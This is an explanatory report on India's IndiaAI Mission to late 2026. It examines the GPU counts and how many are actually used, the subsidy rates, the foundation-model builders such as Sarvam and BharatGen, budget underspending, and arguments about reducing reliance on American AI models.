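# The IndiaAI Mission and India's reliance on American AI models: progress to late 2026

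## What the IndiaAI Mission is and what it set out to do

The IndiaAI Mission is India's national programme for artificial intelligence (AI), run by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The Cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years (a crore is 10 million). The Mission pays part of the computing bills of Indian companies and researchers, funds teams that build AI models, and supports work on data, skills and safety.

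In November 2026 the Financial Express, an Indian business daily, assessed the Mission as an attempt to reduce India's reliance on AI models from American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

People usually judge the Mission's progress by a few official counts. The best known is the figure of more than 45,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The government cited it in June 2026, according to webindia123's *As Digital India turns 11, govt bets on AI, semiconductors* (2026). The counts of projects, prototypes and deployments come from a minister's written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, which the news agency ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). *Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's press office, gives the size of AIKosh, the Mission's online repository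 of datasets and models.

| Measure | Official figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | more than 45,000 | June 2026 |
| Projects with subsidised computing | 237 | July 2026 |
| AI prototypes | 62 | July 2026 |
| AI solutions deployed | 20 | July 2026 |
| National repository (AIKosh) | 7,541 datasets, 273 models | February 2026 |

The table counts what the Mission has lined up, approved or launched. The GPU figure, for instance, covers chips that private companies have committed to the Mission's portal, whether or not anyone is using them. No row measures how many ministries, companies or citizens have switched from relying on an American model to relying on an Indian one.

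### The Cabinet decision and its goals

The Cabinet's announcement survives on the prime minister's website as PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. It divides the work into seven components, which officials now call pillars:

- Compute Capacity: GPUs for startups and researchers, through partnerships with private companies, and a marketplace for AI services.
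- Innovation Centre: Indian foundation models, meaning large AI models that others can adapt to many tasks.
- Datasets Platform: one place to find non-personal data, which became AIKosh.
- Application Development Initiative: AI tools for problems that ministries and state departments put forward.
- FutureSkills: more AI courses at universities, and data and AI labs in smaller cities.
- Startup Financing: easier funding for young AI companies.
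- Safe & Trusted AI: tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible use.

NeuronFeed, a site that follows AI companies, converts the outlay to about $1.25 billion, which implies a rate of about 83 rupees to the dollar. Computing takes the largest share, over 40 per cent according to an analysis cited by Sahdev (2026) in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*.

The Cabinet promised "10,000 or more Graphics Processing Units", the "development and deployment of indigenous Large Multimodal Models" (models that handle speech or images as well as text) and, among its broader purposes, "democratizing computing access". These measures were meant to "ensure the tech sovereignty of India". The Cabinet set a number only for GPUs. It did not specify how many models it wanted, how good they had to be or how many people should use them, and it did not mention American companies in its announcement.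 The Mission passed the GPU target early. In January 2025, MeitY announced that companies had offered more than 18,000 GPUs.

Ministers and officials filled in the details later, and not always consistently. In February 2025, Grover reported in *AI Mission to Take Off with Fresh Allocation* (2025) that the government was planning a domestic foundation model like those in the United States and China. That May, the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, urged the teams then building models to aim for a top-five place in the world "in their respective sectors", according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). A speech company could therefore meet the goal by ranking fifth in speech, even if its model was far behind the best general-purpose chatbot. At the same event, Vaishnaw restated the access goal: "Technology should not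 be left in the hands of a few."

By September 2025 Vaishnaw was shifting the emphasis to smaller models for fields such as health, farming and law. The minister said large general models would still be necessary, but the government would prefer smaller ones because models that solve one sector's problems would be more useful and more in demand. This is a sensible use of a limited budget. It also makes the Mission harder to judge against Silicon Valley, since a good crop-advice model does not reduce an Indian programmer's dependence on American systems.

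The most explicit aim of replacing foreign models is also the most recent. On 9 November 2026, Business Standard reported in *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), citing unnamed officials, that the government might ask critical central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models (those among the most capable available at a given time) completely. Defence and aerospace were the main examples. In two and a half years, the stated ambition had gone from building domestic capacity to possibly excluding foreign products from parts of the state.

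### What it takes to build and run a model

A foundation model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. The models under the Mission range from about 2 billion to more than 100 billion parameters.

Training sets those numbers, which start out random. The training program shows the language model a passage of text, has it predict the next word, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the real word more likely next time. Over an enormous number of steps, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Sahdev likens the computing to a stove and the data to the ingredients. Training a large model takes a big block of GPUs working together for weeks or months. Data is a particular difficulty for Indian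 languages, because most of them have far less digital text than English.

A developer who goes through all of this has trained a model from scratch. A much cheaper route is to download a finished model whose maker has published its weights (an open-weight model) and train it a little further on Indian text. The result may handle Hindi or Tamil better than the original, but most of its ability comes from the original developer's work and money. Both kinds of model can carry an Indian brand name, so a list of "Indian models" can include both.

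Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. One answer takes very little computing compared with training, but every question requires more computing, so a popular model can need more GPUs for inference than for training. A government statement in FintechBizNews' *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases* lists both training and inference as reasons for the shared GPUs. India could train a competent model and still lack enough chips to offer it to a large part of its population.

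Officials sort the Mission's models by size and type. Large language models (LLMs) are for general use, small language models (SLMs) are cheaper to run and usually serve one field, and large multimodal models (LMMs) also take in speech or images.

### How the government chose the builders

On 30 January 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and IT opened the competition with a call for proposals, published in *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Startups, researchers and entrepreneurs could propose a large language model, a small language model or a large multimodal model. The models had to be trained on Indian datasets and address Indian problems in areas such as healthcare, education, agriculture, climate and governance. Assessors were to judge proposals on the team's record, the technical plan, the timetable, the proposed uses, compliance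 with Indian data law, the prospects for growth and the budget. The government could give winners grants and computing credits as they reached milestones, or take a stake in their companies. Winners could also raise private money.

The announcement's firm requirement was that teams use Indian data, which they could do by adapting a foreign model. It did not require them to train a model from scratch, reach a particular score or match a particular foreign model.

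The Ministry of Electronics and IT (MeitY) took applications on a rolling basis and moved fast. On 26 April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup founded in 2023, to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters. The Financial Express, in *Big leap for IndiaAI* (2025), reported 67 applicants and linked the ministry's speed to DeepSeek, the low-cost Chinese model that had unsettled the industry that winter. The ministry counted 506 proposals by 30 April. The two totals probably refer to different stages of the rolling call.

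On 30 May 2025 the ministry added three more startups. Soket AI was to build another open-source model of 120 billion parameters, Gnani AI a 14-billion-parameter speech model, and Gan AI a 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model. Eight more teams followed in September, according to Aryan's *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs*. They were BharatGen (a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay), Fractal Analytics, Tech Mahindra, Avataar AI, Zenteiq, Genloop, NeuroDX and Shodh AI. BharatGen received the largest award, Rs 988.6 crore, for a model that would grow to as many as a trillion parameters, according to Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders*.

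That brought the number of teams to 12. In July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for LLMs and 8 for SLMs. The number of teams had not changed, since Business Standard still attributed the 20 models to 12 startups in November. The 12 teams are a separate count from the 12 LLM proposals, and the 20 models are different from the 20 deployed solutions that the Mission also reports. Two weeks after Vaishnaw's reply, ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) described the 12 LLM proposals as multimodal models.

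Some of the twenty approved proposals have yet to produce finished models. In November 2026 an official told Business Standard that Gnani, Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI were working to release language models over the next 12 to 15 months, which runs into early 2028. On 26 November MeitY launched the Chariot-1 models and described their developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, as one of the first four teams, according to Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). No company of that name is on the May 2025 list. Chariot-1 includes a text-to-speech model, which was Gan AI's assignment, so the most likely explanation is that Gan AI changed its name.

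### "Sovereign" models and four tests of reliance

Vaishnaw called the 20 proposals "indigenous" and "sovereign". PIB made the fullest claim of sovereignty in February 2026, when it described Sarvam's products as "Developed end-to-end within the country", from computing infrastructure through models to applications. Taken literally, that is wrong about the infrastructure. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists the Mission's chip suppliers as Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon's cloud arm AWS and Google, which are all American companies.

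People in the industry tend to use the word "sovereign" more carefully. An interviewee in Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026) described sovereignty as a stack, with chips at the bottom, models in the middle and applications on top. The interviewee said India was competing in models, but said of chips, "We will have to import." In practice, Indian officials use "sovereign" for a model that an Indian team develops in India with state backing, on foreign hardware.

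Because the word covers so much, it helps to split reliance into four tests: capability, use, control and assured access.

Capability means whether domestic models are good enough, which depends on the task. A small speech model may transcribe a farmer's call in Marathi well but be useless for writing software.

The test of use is whether people and institutions choose the domestic models. A model can be Indian-owned without passing this test. MeitY says that Chariot-1's developer trained it from scratch in India, so its weights are Indian, but it could not yet have passed the test of use on launch day, and many well-made models never do. If the government orders critical departments to avoid foreign systems, those departments will use Indian models more whether or not the models have improved. Their usage will therefore be weaker evidence of quality than usage by people who are free to choose.

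Control concerns who owns the chips, the weights and the hosting (the servers that run the model), which can all have different owners. A model trained from scratch on the Mission's GPUs is under Indian control on two of these three counts, because its weights are Indian and its servers are Indian-run, but the chips in those servers are American.

Assured access means that no foreign company or government could cut India off from the AI it uses. An American frontier model accessed over the internet may be the best tool for a job and still not meet this standard. The risk became concrete in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to advanced AI. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) recounts how the restriction gave new force to a warning of "technological colonisation" from Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan.

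The tests can also conflict within a single company. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan discuss an announcement by Sarvam, the company the government picked first to build India's own models. Sarvam said in late 2026 that it would offer customers inference on open-weight models, several of them Chinese. Once Sarvam has a copy of such a model on servers in India, its maker cannot take it back, so the model does well on assured access, at least until the servers need new chips. It fails the test of use, because each request it answers is one that an Indian model did not answer.

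## Official computing figures: GPUs onboarded, sanctioned and used

Private companies own the 45,000 GPUs in the official count. They buy the chips, house them in their own data centres and rent them out at tender prices, and the Mission pays part of the rent for users it approves. After a company commits a GPU, it must still be installed, assigned to a project and used, and the number of GPUs falls sharply over these stages.

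### How the shared computing facility works

The Ministry of Electronics and IT (MeitY) invited the first bids in August 2024. In January 2025 it reported that 19 companies had bid and 10 had passed the technical review, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data-centre company Yotta. The lowest bidder for each type of chip set the price, and other companies could rent out that type through the Mission only if they agreed to match it. Officials call an approved company "empanelled" and its promised chips "onboarded". Approval lasts 36 months, and the two sides can extend it by 12.

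Each company then had six months to make its GPUs available, and had to connect its systems to the IndiaAI Compute Portal, where users apply. According to Communications Today's *The IndiaAI GPU procurement makes progress*, every request for a given chip goes to the lowest bidder until that company runs out, and only then to the others in rotation, so a company that matched the lowest price without setting it can wait a long time for its first customer. By late April 2025, Yotta, E2E Networks and NxtGen had connected to the portal and were offering 11,657 GPUs between them, including 9,216 from Yotta.

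Startups, small businesses, universities, students and government bodies apply for computing time through the portal. Larger requests get an extra review, as Singh explained in *India's AI compute race* (2026). The Mission normally pays up to 40 per cent of the bill and the user pays the rest. Teams building foundation models get 100 per cent, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. That conflicts with the same article's figures for Sarvam, which show a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore on a cost of Rs 246.71 crore, or 40 per cent.

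Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, government bodies ran 78, startups and small firms 76, and academics and students 36, according to the news agency IANS in *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). Four months later, 237 projects had been approved.

### What an hour costs

Providers charge by the GPU hour, meaning one GPU for one hour. The bids below are for a single chip rented on demand and come from the Ministry of Electronics and IT's May 2025 price list. The market prices are those the ministry used for comparison in January 2025, when it had no bids for the newer B200.

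| Chip | Lowest bid (Rs per hour) | User pays after 40% subsidy | Ministry's market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 323 | 194 | none given |
| AMD MI300X | 168 | 101 | 378 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 153 | 92 | 480 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140 | 84 | 645 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 58 | 35 | 110 |
| Nvidia L4 | 45 | 27 | 221 |

Officials usually quote one figure, about Rs 65 an hour after subsidy. Outlook Respawn's *India's GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) converted that to about 67 US cents in July 2026. The figure averages the prices of very different chips. An L4 is a small chip for running finished models, while a B200 suits the heaviest training and costs seven times as much. In March 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that the average lowest bid was about Rs 115. Taking 40 per cent off gives Rs 69, close to the official figure.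 A team training a large model on H100s, the chips most Indian developers want for such training, pays about Rs 92.

The discount from market prices is real, but the ministry's measure of it is unreliable. The ministry put the market price of a single H100 SXM at Rs 480 an hour and that of a server with eight of them at Rs 11,208, or Rs 1,401 per chip. The lowest bid at the time was Rs 170 per chip in both cases. The ministry therefore reported a discount of 65 per cent on the single chip and 88 per cent on the server, and the lower figure is more believable.

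It is also almost two years old. In October 2026 an official told Business Standard that the bid prices were "much lower compared to GPU prices anywhere else", but did not give a current market rate. The Mission's GPUs are still cheap, but it is uncertain how far their prices are below the market rate.

### From 34,333 to 45,000

The first tender brought in 18,417 GPUs and the second 15,916, which made 34,333 by May 2025. By March 2026 the total was 38,231.

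Official GPU totals from June to October 2026 disagree. On 22 June, a government fact sheet still gave the total as more than 38,000, according to IANS's *From AI to data centres, India emerges as global digital power* (2026). Five days later, MeitY put it at over 45,000. The portal listed about 38,000 in July, according to Outlook Respawn, and in mid-October the ministry's website still gave "more than 38 thousand", in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. Either some official pages are out of date, or the 45,000 includes roughly 7,000 GPUs that companies had promised but not yet put on the portal. The second explanation fits the July listing better.

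Outlook Respawn also repeats a count of about 62,000 GPUs across the Mission's wider "ecosystem" and a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. The target looks out of reach, because the tender MeitY was running in October was for 10,000 more GPUs, which would raise the count of 45,000 to about 55,000.

### Installed, assigned and in use

Far fewer GPUs have reached users than companies have committed.

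| Date | GPUs | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 18,693 | offered in the first tender |
| February 2025 | 14,461 | already installed by the bidders |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | onboarded |
| June 2025 | about 17,300 | installed |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | onboarded |
| March 2026 (reported) | 12,638 | assigned to users |
| March 2026 (reported) | 7,418 | in use |
| June 2026 | more than 45,000 | onboarded |

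The second row comes from a government reply to the Rajya Sabha in February 2025. Most of the first-round GPUs were already in Indian data centres before the Mission listed any of them on its portal. For those chips, the tender lowered the price and gave small users access, but it did not add to the country's stock.

By June 2025 companies had installed half of the GPUs they had committed. E2E Networks had all of its 1,256 running, while Cyfuture, a newer entrant, had 80 of its 1,184, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. Jio and the data-centre company CtrlS had not yet deployed theirs and told officials they had until 7 August.

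The most recent figures on use come from a letter that the Mission's management sent to the providers. The Economic Times reported on the letter, and the blog veda.ng lists its figures as 33,099 GPUs committed, 12,638 assigned and 7,418 used, or 22 per cent of those committed. MeitY has not published these figures, but they come from its own agency and went to the companies best placed to dispute them, so they deserve more weight than an outside estimate. If use has not grown since, about a sixth of the 45,000 GPUs are in use.

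Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. A startup that receives a 40 per cent subsidy must still pay the other 60 per cent. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant whom Singh interviewed, said that a seven-day limit on leases made it risky to adapt an existing model, since the job may take longer than the lease. Kate also said that more than 60 per cent of startups asking for GPUs wanted them for inference. A company selling an AI service at a fixed price needs the same chips at the same cost every month, which short contracts do not guarantee.

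### The sanctioned hours do not add up

In July and August 2026 ministers told Parliament that the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU hours for the 237 projects. That is about 2.4 per cent of the 394 million GPU hours that 45,000 GPUs would provide if they ran around the clock for a year.

The average is roughly 39,000 GPU-hours per project, or eight GPUs running for just under seven months. That is plenty for adapting a model or running experiments, and it could cover training a model of about a billion parameters from scratch. A larger model can need much more. Dileep Gupta, an Indian software entrepreneur quoted by Outlook Respawn, put the rental cost of training a 10-billion-parameter model at Rs 15 crore to Rs 20 crore. The lower sum buys about 3.1 lakh GPU-hours at the ministry's old market price of Rs 480 an hour, eight times the project average, and far more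 at the subsidised price.

Sarvam's award shows that the government's figure of 93.18 lakh sanctioned GPU hours cannot be complete. The company received 4,096 H100s from Yotta, which would use that many hours in about 95 days. Its lease reportedly ran for six months, or about 177 lakh hours, nearly double the government's national total. Dividing the reported bill of Rs 246.71 crore by Rs 139 per hour, the lowest six-month bid for that chip in January 2025, also gives about 177 lakh hours.

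The subsidy figures support the same conclusion. The reported computing subsidy is more than Rs 1,100 crore. Spread over 93.18 lakh hours, it comes to about Rs 1,180 an hour, ten times the average unsubsidised GPU rental price of Rs 115. At that price, those hours would cost only Rs 107 crore in total.

The hours and the subsidy therefore almost certainly cover different sets of grants. Most likely the 93.18 lakh hours cover ordinary applications through the portal, while the subsidy total also includes the large awards to teams building foundation models. In a separate Rajya Sabha exchange, reported by Bizz Buzz, the science minister Jitendra Singh said that models of 30 billion parameters or more also get computing from "additional sources", which hints at this split, but he did not name the sources. The August reply, as reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute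 Projects*, repeats the hours figure without reconciling it with the subsidy. The gap remains unexplained, and the 93.18 lakh hours are a poor guide to how much computing the Mission has paid for.

### Spare capacity and foreign customers

By October 2026, the government was likely to encourage providers to rent their onboarded GPUs to customers anywhere in the world because, as a senior official told Business Standard, "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The providers had asked for this to stay profitable until Indian demand picked up. Foreign customers would pay commercial rates, because the Mission's prices are for approved Indian users.

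Two weeks later, *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), also in Business Standard, described Indian AI companies struggling to secure chips, memory and power. Both accounts can be true, because a startup that needs a few hundred recent GPUs within a week, and for a year, gets little from idle chips that require an application and come with a short lease. The Mission's own rules therefore partly explain what the official called "not enough uptake".

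Foreign sales would also change what the headline number means, because a GPU used entirely by a company in Singapore or California could still count towards India's shared capacity.

For the new round of 10,000 GPUs, MeitY will buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winning companies in advance and allocate it as applications arrive. The government will now bear the cost of idle chips, which providers bore before. Five years of continuous use of 10,000 GPUs is 438 million hours, which at the average bid of Rs 115 an hour would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, nearly half the Mission's entire budget. The government may get a lower price for such a long commitment, or buy only part of the time, but officials have not said which. The purchase will improve providers' income figures even if no more Indians use the chips.

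### How the pool compares with foreign laboratories

The 45,000 GPUs belong to more than a dozen companies with data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. GPUs have to exchange results constantly during training, so a developer needs thousands of similar chips in one place with very fast links between them, and chips in another city are little help.

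The initial mix of chips was well suited to training. Of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round, 12,896 were H100s and 1,480 were the more powerful H200s, about 77 per cent in total. But Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh in June 2026 that a major portion of the available GPUs suited inference better than frontier training. This is hard to reconcile with the first-round figures, but it may be true of the chips added later or of those available to rent.

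The government has also ordered its own system, of about 1.1 exaflops, for a state data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, and one H100 can do about a thousandth of that at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. If the government's figure uses that precision, the new system will match about 1,100 H100s, roughly a quarter of what Sarvam had.

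In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his AI company, xAI, had brought 100,000 H100s online in a single cluster. That is more than twice as many GPUs as India's whole programme had onboarded by June 2026, and the largest clusters have grown since 2024. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, the biggest allocation the Mission had made by mid-2025, equal about 4 per cent of xAI's 2024 cluster.

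## Budget and subsidy records: where the money went

By the end of December 2025, almost 22 months after the Cabinet approved the Mission, the government had spent about Rs 276 crore on it, less than 3 per cent of the Rs 10,371.92 crore outlay. The yearly figures behind this total come from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a parliamentary review of MeitY's budget.

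### Yearly budgets and actual spending

India's financial year runs from April to March. For each year, the finance ministry publishes a budget before the year starts, a revised estimate in its later months, and actual spending after it ends.

| Financial year | First budget (Rs crore) | Revised budget | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
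| 2026-27 | 1,000 | not in the March 2026 review | not in the March 2026 review |

Only the last column shows money spent, and commentators sometimes confuse it with the others. Sahdev, for example, gives about Rs 800 crore as the "actual utilisation" for 2025-26. That was the revised budget, and by December the Mission had used less than a third of it. To use the rest by March, it would have had to spend Rs 543 crore in three months, about twice its total spending until then. Even counting the full Rs 800 crore as spent, Menon (2026) finds in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, written for the research organisation PRS Legislative Research, that the Mission has used less than half of its budget since launch.

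Actual spending for the first year, the revised budget for the second and the initial budget for the third add up to Rs 1,819 crore, or 17.5 per cent of the five-year outlay. Most of that was still planned spending when the committee reported in March 2026. To use the whole outlay by March 2029, the government would have to spend nearly Rs 4,300 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times the 2026-27 budget.

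MeitY told the committee that it had used the Mission's first phase to set up institutions, consult and write guidelines, and that spending had since picked up. This explanation is believable for 2024-25 but less convincing for 2025-26, because the ministry had already signed up 34,333 GPUs and chosen four model builders by the end of May 2025. MeitY also said that the India AI Impact Summit, which it held in Delhi in February 2026, had affected the Mission's spending plans.

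Slow spending then helped shrink the next budget. MeitY asked for Rs 2,000 crore for 2026-27, and the finance ministry gave it half after considering past spending and other factors. The committee was concerned that MeitY "has not been able to convince the Ministry of Finance" to provide enough money at the start of the year, according to the news site ThePrint. MeitY may not have pushed very hard. When the committee asked for its priority schemes for 2026-27, the ministry named five, including semiconductors and cyber security, but not the IndiaAI Mission.

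The subsidy's design also keeps spending low, because the Mission pays nothing for GPUs that nobody rents. At the average bid of Rs 115 an hour, a 40 per cent subsidy comes to Rs 46. If the 7,418 GPUs in use at the last count ran nonstop, the subsidy would cost about Rs 300 crore a year, about a third of what the government set aside annually for computing.

### How the government divided the outlay

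In December 2024 the government gave the Rajya Sabha a breakdown of the outlay by pillar (Rajya Sabha, 2024). It repeated the figures in a later reply to the Lok Sabha, after renaming the Innovation Centre pillar "Foundation Model".

| Pillar | Rs crore | Share of outlay |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (Foundation Model) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
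| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingencies | 102.69 | 1.0% |

Computing and foundation models together account for 63 per cent of the budget. The government set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies as for safety work. The Startup Financing pillar is nearly as large as the model-building pillar, and MeitY aims to use it to finance 1,050 young companies, an average of about Rs 1.85 crore each.

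These are plans from the start of the programme, and the committee published actual spending only for the Mission as a whole. In early 2026, *India AI Mission*, an analysis by the think-tank Takshashila Institution, concluded that much of the spending so far had gone on computing subsidies and that the other pillars were getting little attention. It suggested that the subsidies also serve to create customers for Indian data centres. Those data centres run on American chips, so part of the money meant to build up domestic AI pays for foreign hardware.

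### Who received the computing subsidy

ThePrint analysed 304 approvals on the Mission's computing portal up to 8 October 2026, covering Rs 1,275 crore of subsidy. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan summarise the results. The last row below is what remains after subtracting the groups they list.

| Recipient | Subsidy (Rs crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model builders (16 approvals) | 1,058 | 83% |
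| Government departments and state-owned companies | about 159 | 12.5% |
| Researchers, students and fellows | about 10 | 0.8% |
| Everyone else | about 47 | 3.7% |

An approval for a model builder was worth Rs 66 crore on average, about 90 times the average of about Rs 75 lakh (Rs 7.5 million) for the other 288 approvals. Official project counts don't reflect this gap. In March 2026 academics and students ran 36 of the 190 approved projects, or 19 per cent, but their share of the money was 0.8 per cent.

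Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan also mention that some researchers received a subsidy of Rs 18. These researchers probably had approval for a single hour each on a small chip. The lowest bid for an Nvidia L4, the cheapest Nvidia chip among those compared earlier, was Rs 45 an hour, and 40 per cent of that is Rs 18. It is unclear whether they wanted only an hour for a trivial test run or had asked for more, which would be a failure of the scheme.

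The government has committed the Rs 1,275 crore but has paid out much less. Even if the Mission had used its entire revised budget for 2025-26, it would have spent Rs 819 crore on everything since launch. Takshashila's February 2026 statement that the Mission had "disbursed" more than Rs 1,100 crore in computing subsidy therefore cannot be right.

BharatGen's reported award of Rs 988.6 crore and Sarvam's computing subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore add up to Rs 1,087 crore, more than ThePrint found for all the model builders together. Part of BharatGen's award must therefore be missing from the portal's subsidy figures. That part may be a cash grant from the model-building pillar, or computing that the Mission has promised for later.

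### Is the subsidy 25, 40 or 100 per cent?

Published accounts of the Mission's share of computing costs range from 25 to 100 per cent, partly because plans changed. Early on, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, talked of the government funding up to half the cost of building computing facilities with private partners, according to Zee Business' *Centre to fund up to 50% of AI compute infra*. The ministry eventually chose to subsidise rent instead, at up to 40 per cent.

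The 100 per cent figure applies only to training foundation models. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* takes it from the news site Moneycontrol, whose unnamed source said the 40 per cent rate was for other work, such as inference and industry-specific applications. Sarvam's recorded subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore is inconsistent with this account, since it is only 40 per cent of the company's bill for training a foundation model.

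The government's stake in Sarvam may explain the difference. In June 2026 Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported, citing the Economic Times, that Sarvam had given the government compulsorily convertible debentures in return for computing support. These are debts that must later convert into shares instead of being repaid in cash, often at a price based on the company's next funding round. This lets a government support a young company without first agreeing on its value. An official told the Economic Times that the Mission's support had to give the state something of value in return, even when the state had not made an ordinary investment.

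Officials expected the debentures to become a stake of 1 to 2 per cent during a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion. At the mid-2026 exchange rate of roughly Rs 97 to the dollar, that stake would be worth between Rs 145 crore and Rs 290 crore. At the same valuation, the Rs 98.68 crore subsidy would buy 0.7 per cent of the company, and the other 60 per cent of Sarvam's bill, Rs 148 crore, would buy 1 per cent. The whole bill would buy 1.7 per cent.

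The expected stake therefore fits best if the government covered the whole bill and took debentures for at least part of it. Both rates would then be right, because the government would have paid 100 per cent of the cost but given away only 40 per cent. This is an inference from the arithmetic. The government could also get a 1 per cent stake with the smaller sum if the debentures convert at a discount of about a third.

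The 25 per cent figure is harder to explain. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) describes support for startups building sovereign models that covers "up to 25% of compute costs" through a mix of grants and equity, but doesn't mention either of the other rates. The figure might be an extra contribution on top of the usual 40 per cent, or it might be a mistake. Sarvam's award is better evidence because the amounts are in rupees.

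The conversion was still pending in June 2026. A stake of 1 or 2 per cent would earn the state some money if Sarvam does well, but would give it almost no say in how the company is run. Private investors have much more money at risk. The Indian IT company HCLTech led the first $234 million of the round, and the American venture-capital firms Bessemer and Khosla took part.

### Should the money go to data instead?

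Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, argues that the Mission spends too much on computing and too little on data. Computing gets cheaper every year because large companies compete to lower its price, with or without Indian subsidies. Sahdev also expects a GPU bought in 2026 to be scrap by the mid-2030s.

Data in Indian languages is becoming scarcer. Machine-written text is filling the web, and models trained on it lose rare words and regional usages first. The last fluent speakers of some languages are dying. Privacy law, for good reasons, is making it more expensive to assemble large collections of human speech and writing. Sahdev would pay people to record languages with little written material, and would digitise court records, university theses and the tapes of All India Radio, the public broadcaster.

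The official split supports this case more strongly than Sahdev's own argument did, since the government allotted 23 times as much to computing as to the datasets pillar. But that comparison leaves out some spending on data. MeitY's 2025-26 targets for the foundation-model pillar included collecting and labelling data in 12 languages, and the government's translation platform, Bhashini, belongs to a separate national programme.

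Sahdev is also partly wrong about who bears the cost of ageing chips, because the private companies that own the shared GPUs lose money as the chips lose value. Sahdev's objection applies better to the prepaid tender for 10,000 more GPUs and to the separate cluster of 3,000 GPUs that the government is setting up for sensitive work.

The best reply is that a team that waits for cheap computing will build a model that is already out of date, because the leading models keep improving while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls. This is a bigger problem if the aim is to replace foreign models. Falling prices in the long run also did not help the Indian AI companies that were struggling to get chips in October 2026.

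None of this defeats Sahdev's proposal, which is about where to spend additional money. Sahdev accepts that researchers need subsidised machines. Moving Rs 200 crore from computing to datasets would double the datasets budget and cut the computing budget, which has a great deal of unspent money, by only about 4 per cent. BasisPoint Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* gives a further reason to doubt that more chips are the priority. It argues that companies buy computing when they have customers for what they build, and that chips sit idle without that demand. At India's national supercomputing facilities, GPU use fell from about 60 per cent in 2023 to 57 per cent in 2024.

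More funding would not guarantee more data, because recording speakers in remote districts takes trained staff, consent procedures and years of steady work. The Mission spent less than 3 per cent of its outlay in 22 months, so it might be slow to collect data too.

### Does backing a few champions build an industry?

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that supporting foundation models is a legitimate national priority, but they object to committees choosing a few companies and giving them most of the scarce public computing while independent researchers and small firms struggle for access. They argue that an AI industry also needs companies that make chips, run models for customers, collect data and sell security products. Since most new companies in these fields will fail, they want public policy to make it easy for many people to try.

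Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan give an example from security. Underground markets have begun selling the prompts and answers that pass through companies running AI models, reportedly for about $1,000 per terabyte. Some of this material contains passwords or details of banks' internal systems. Indian businesses need protection against such leaks, and the two writers ask why hundreds of Indian startups are not trying to sell it. They blame the conditions under which the industry is growing.

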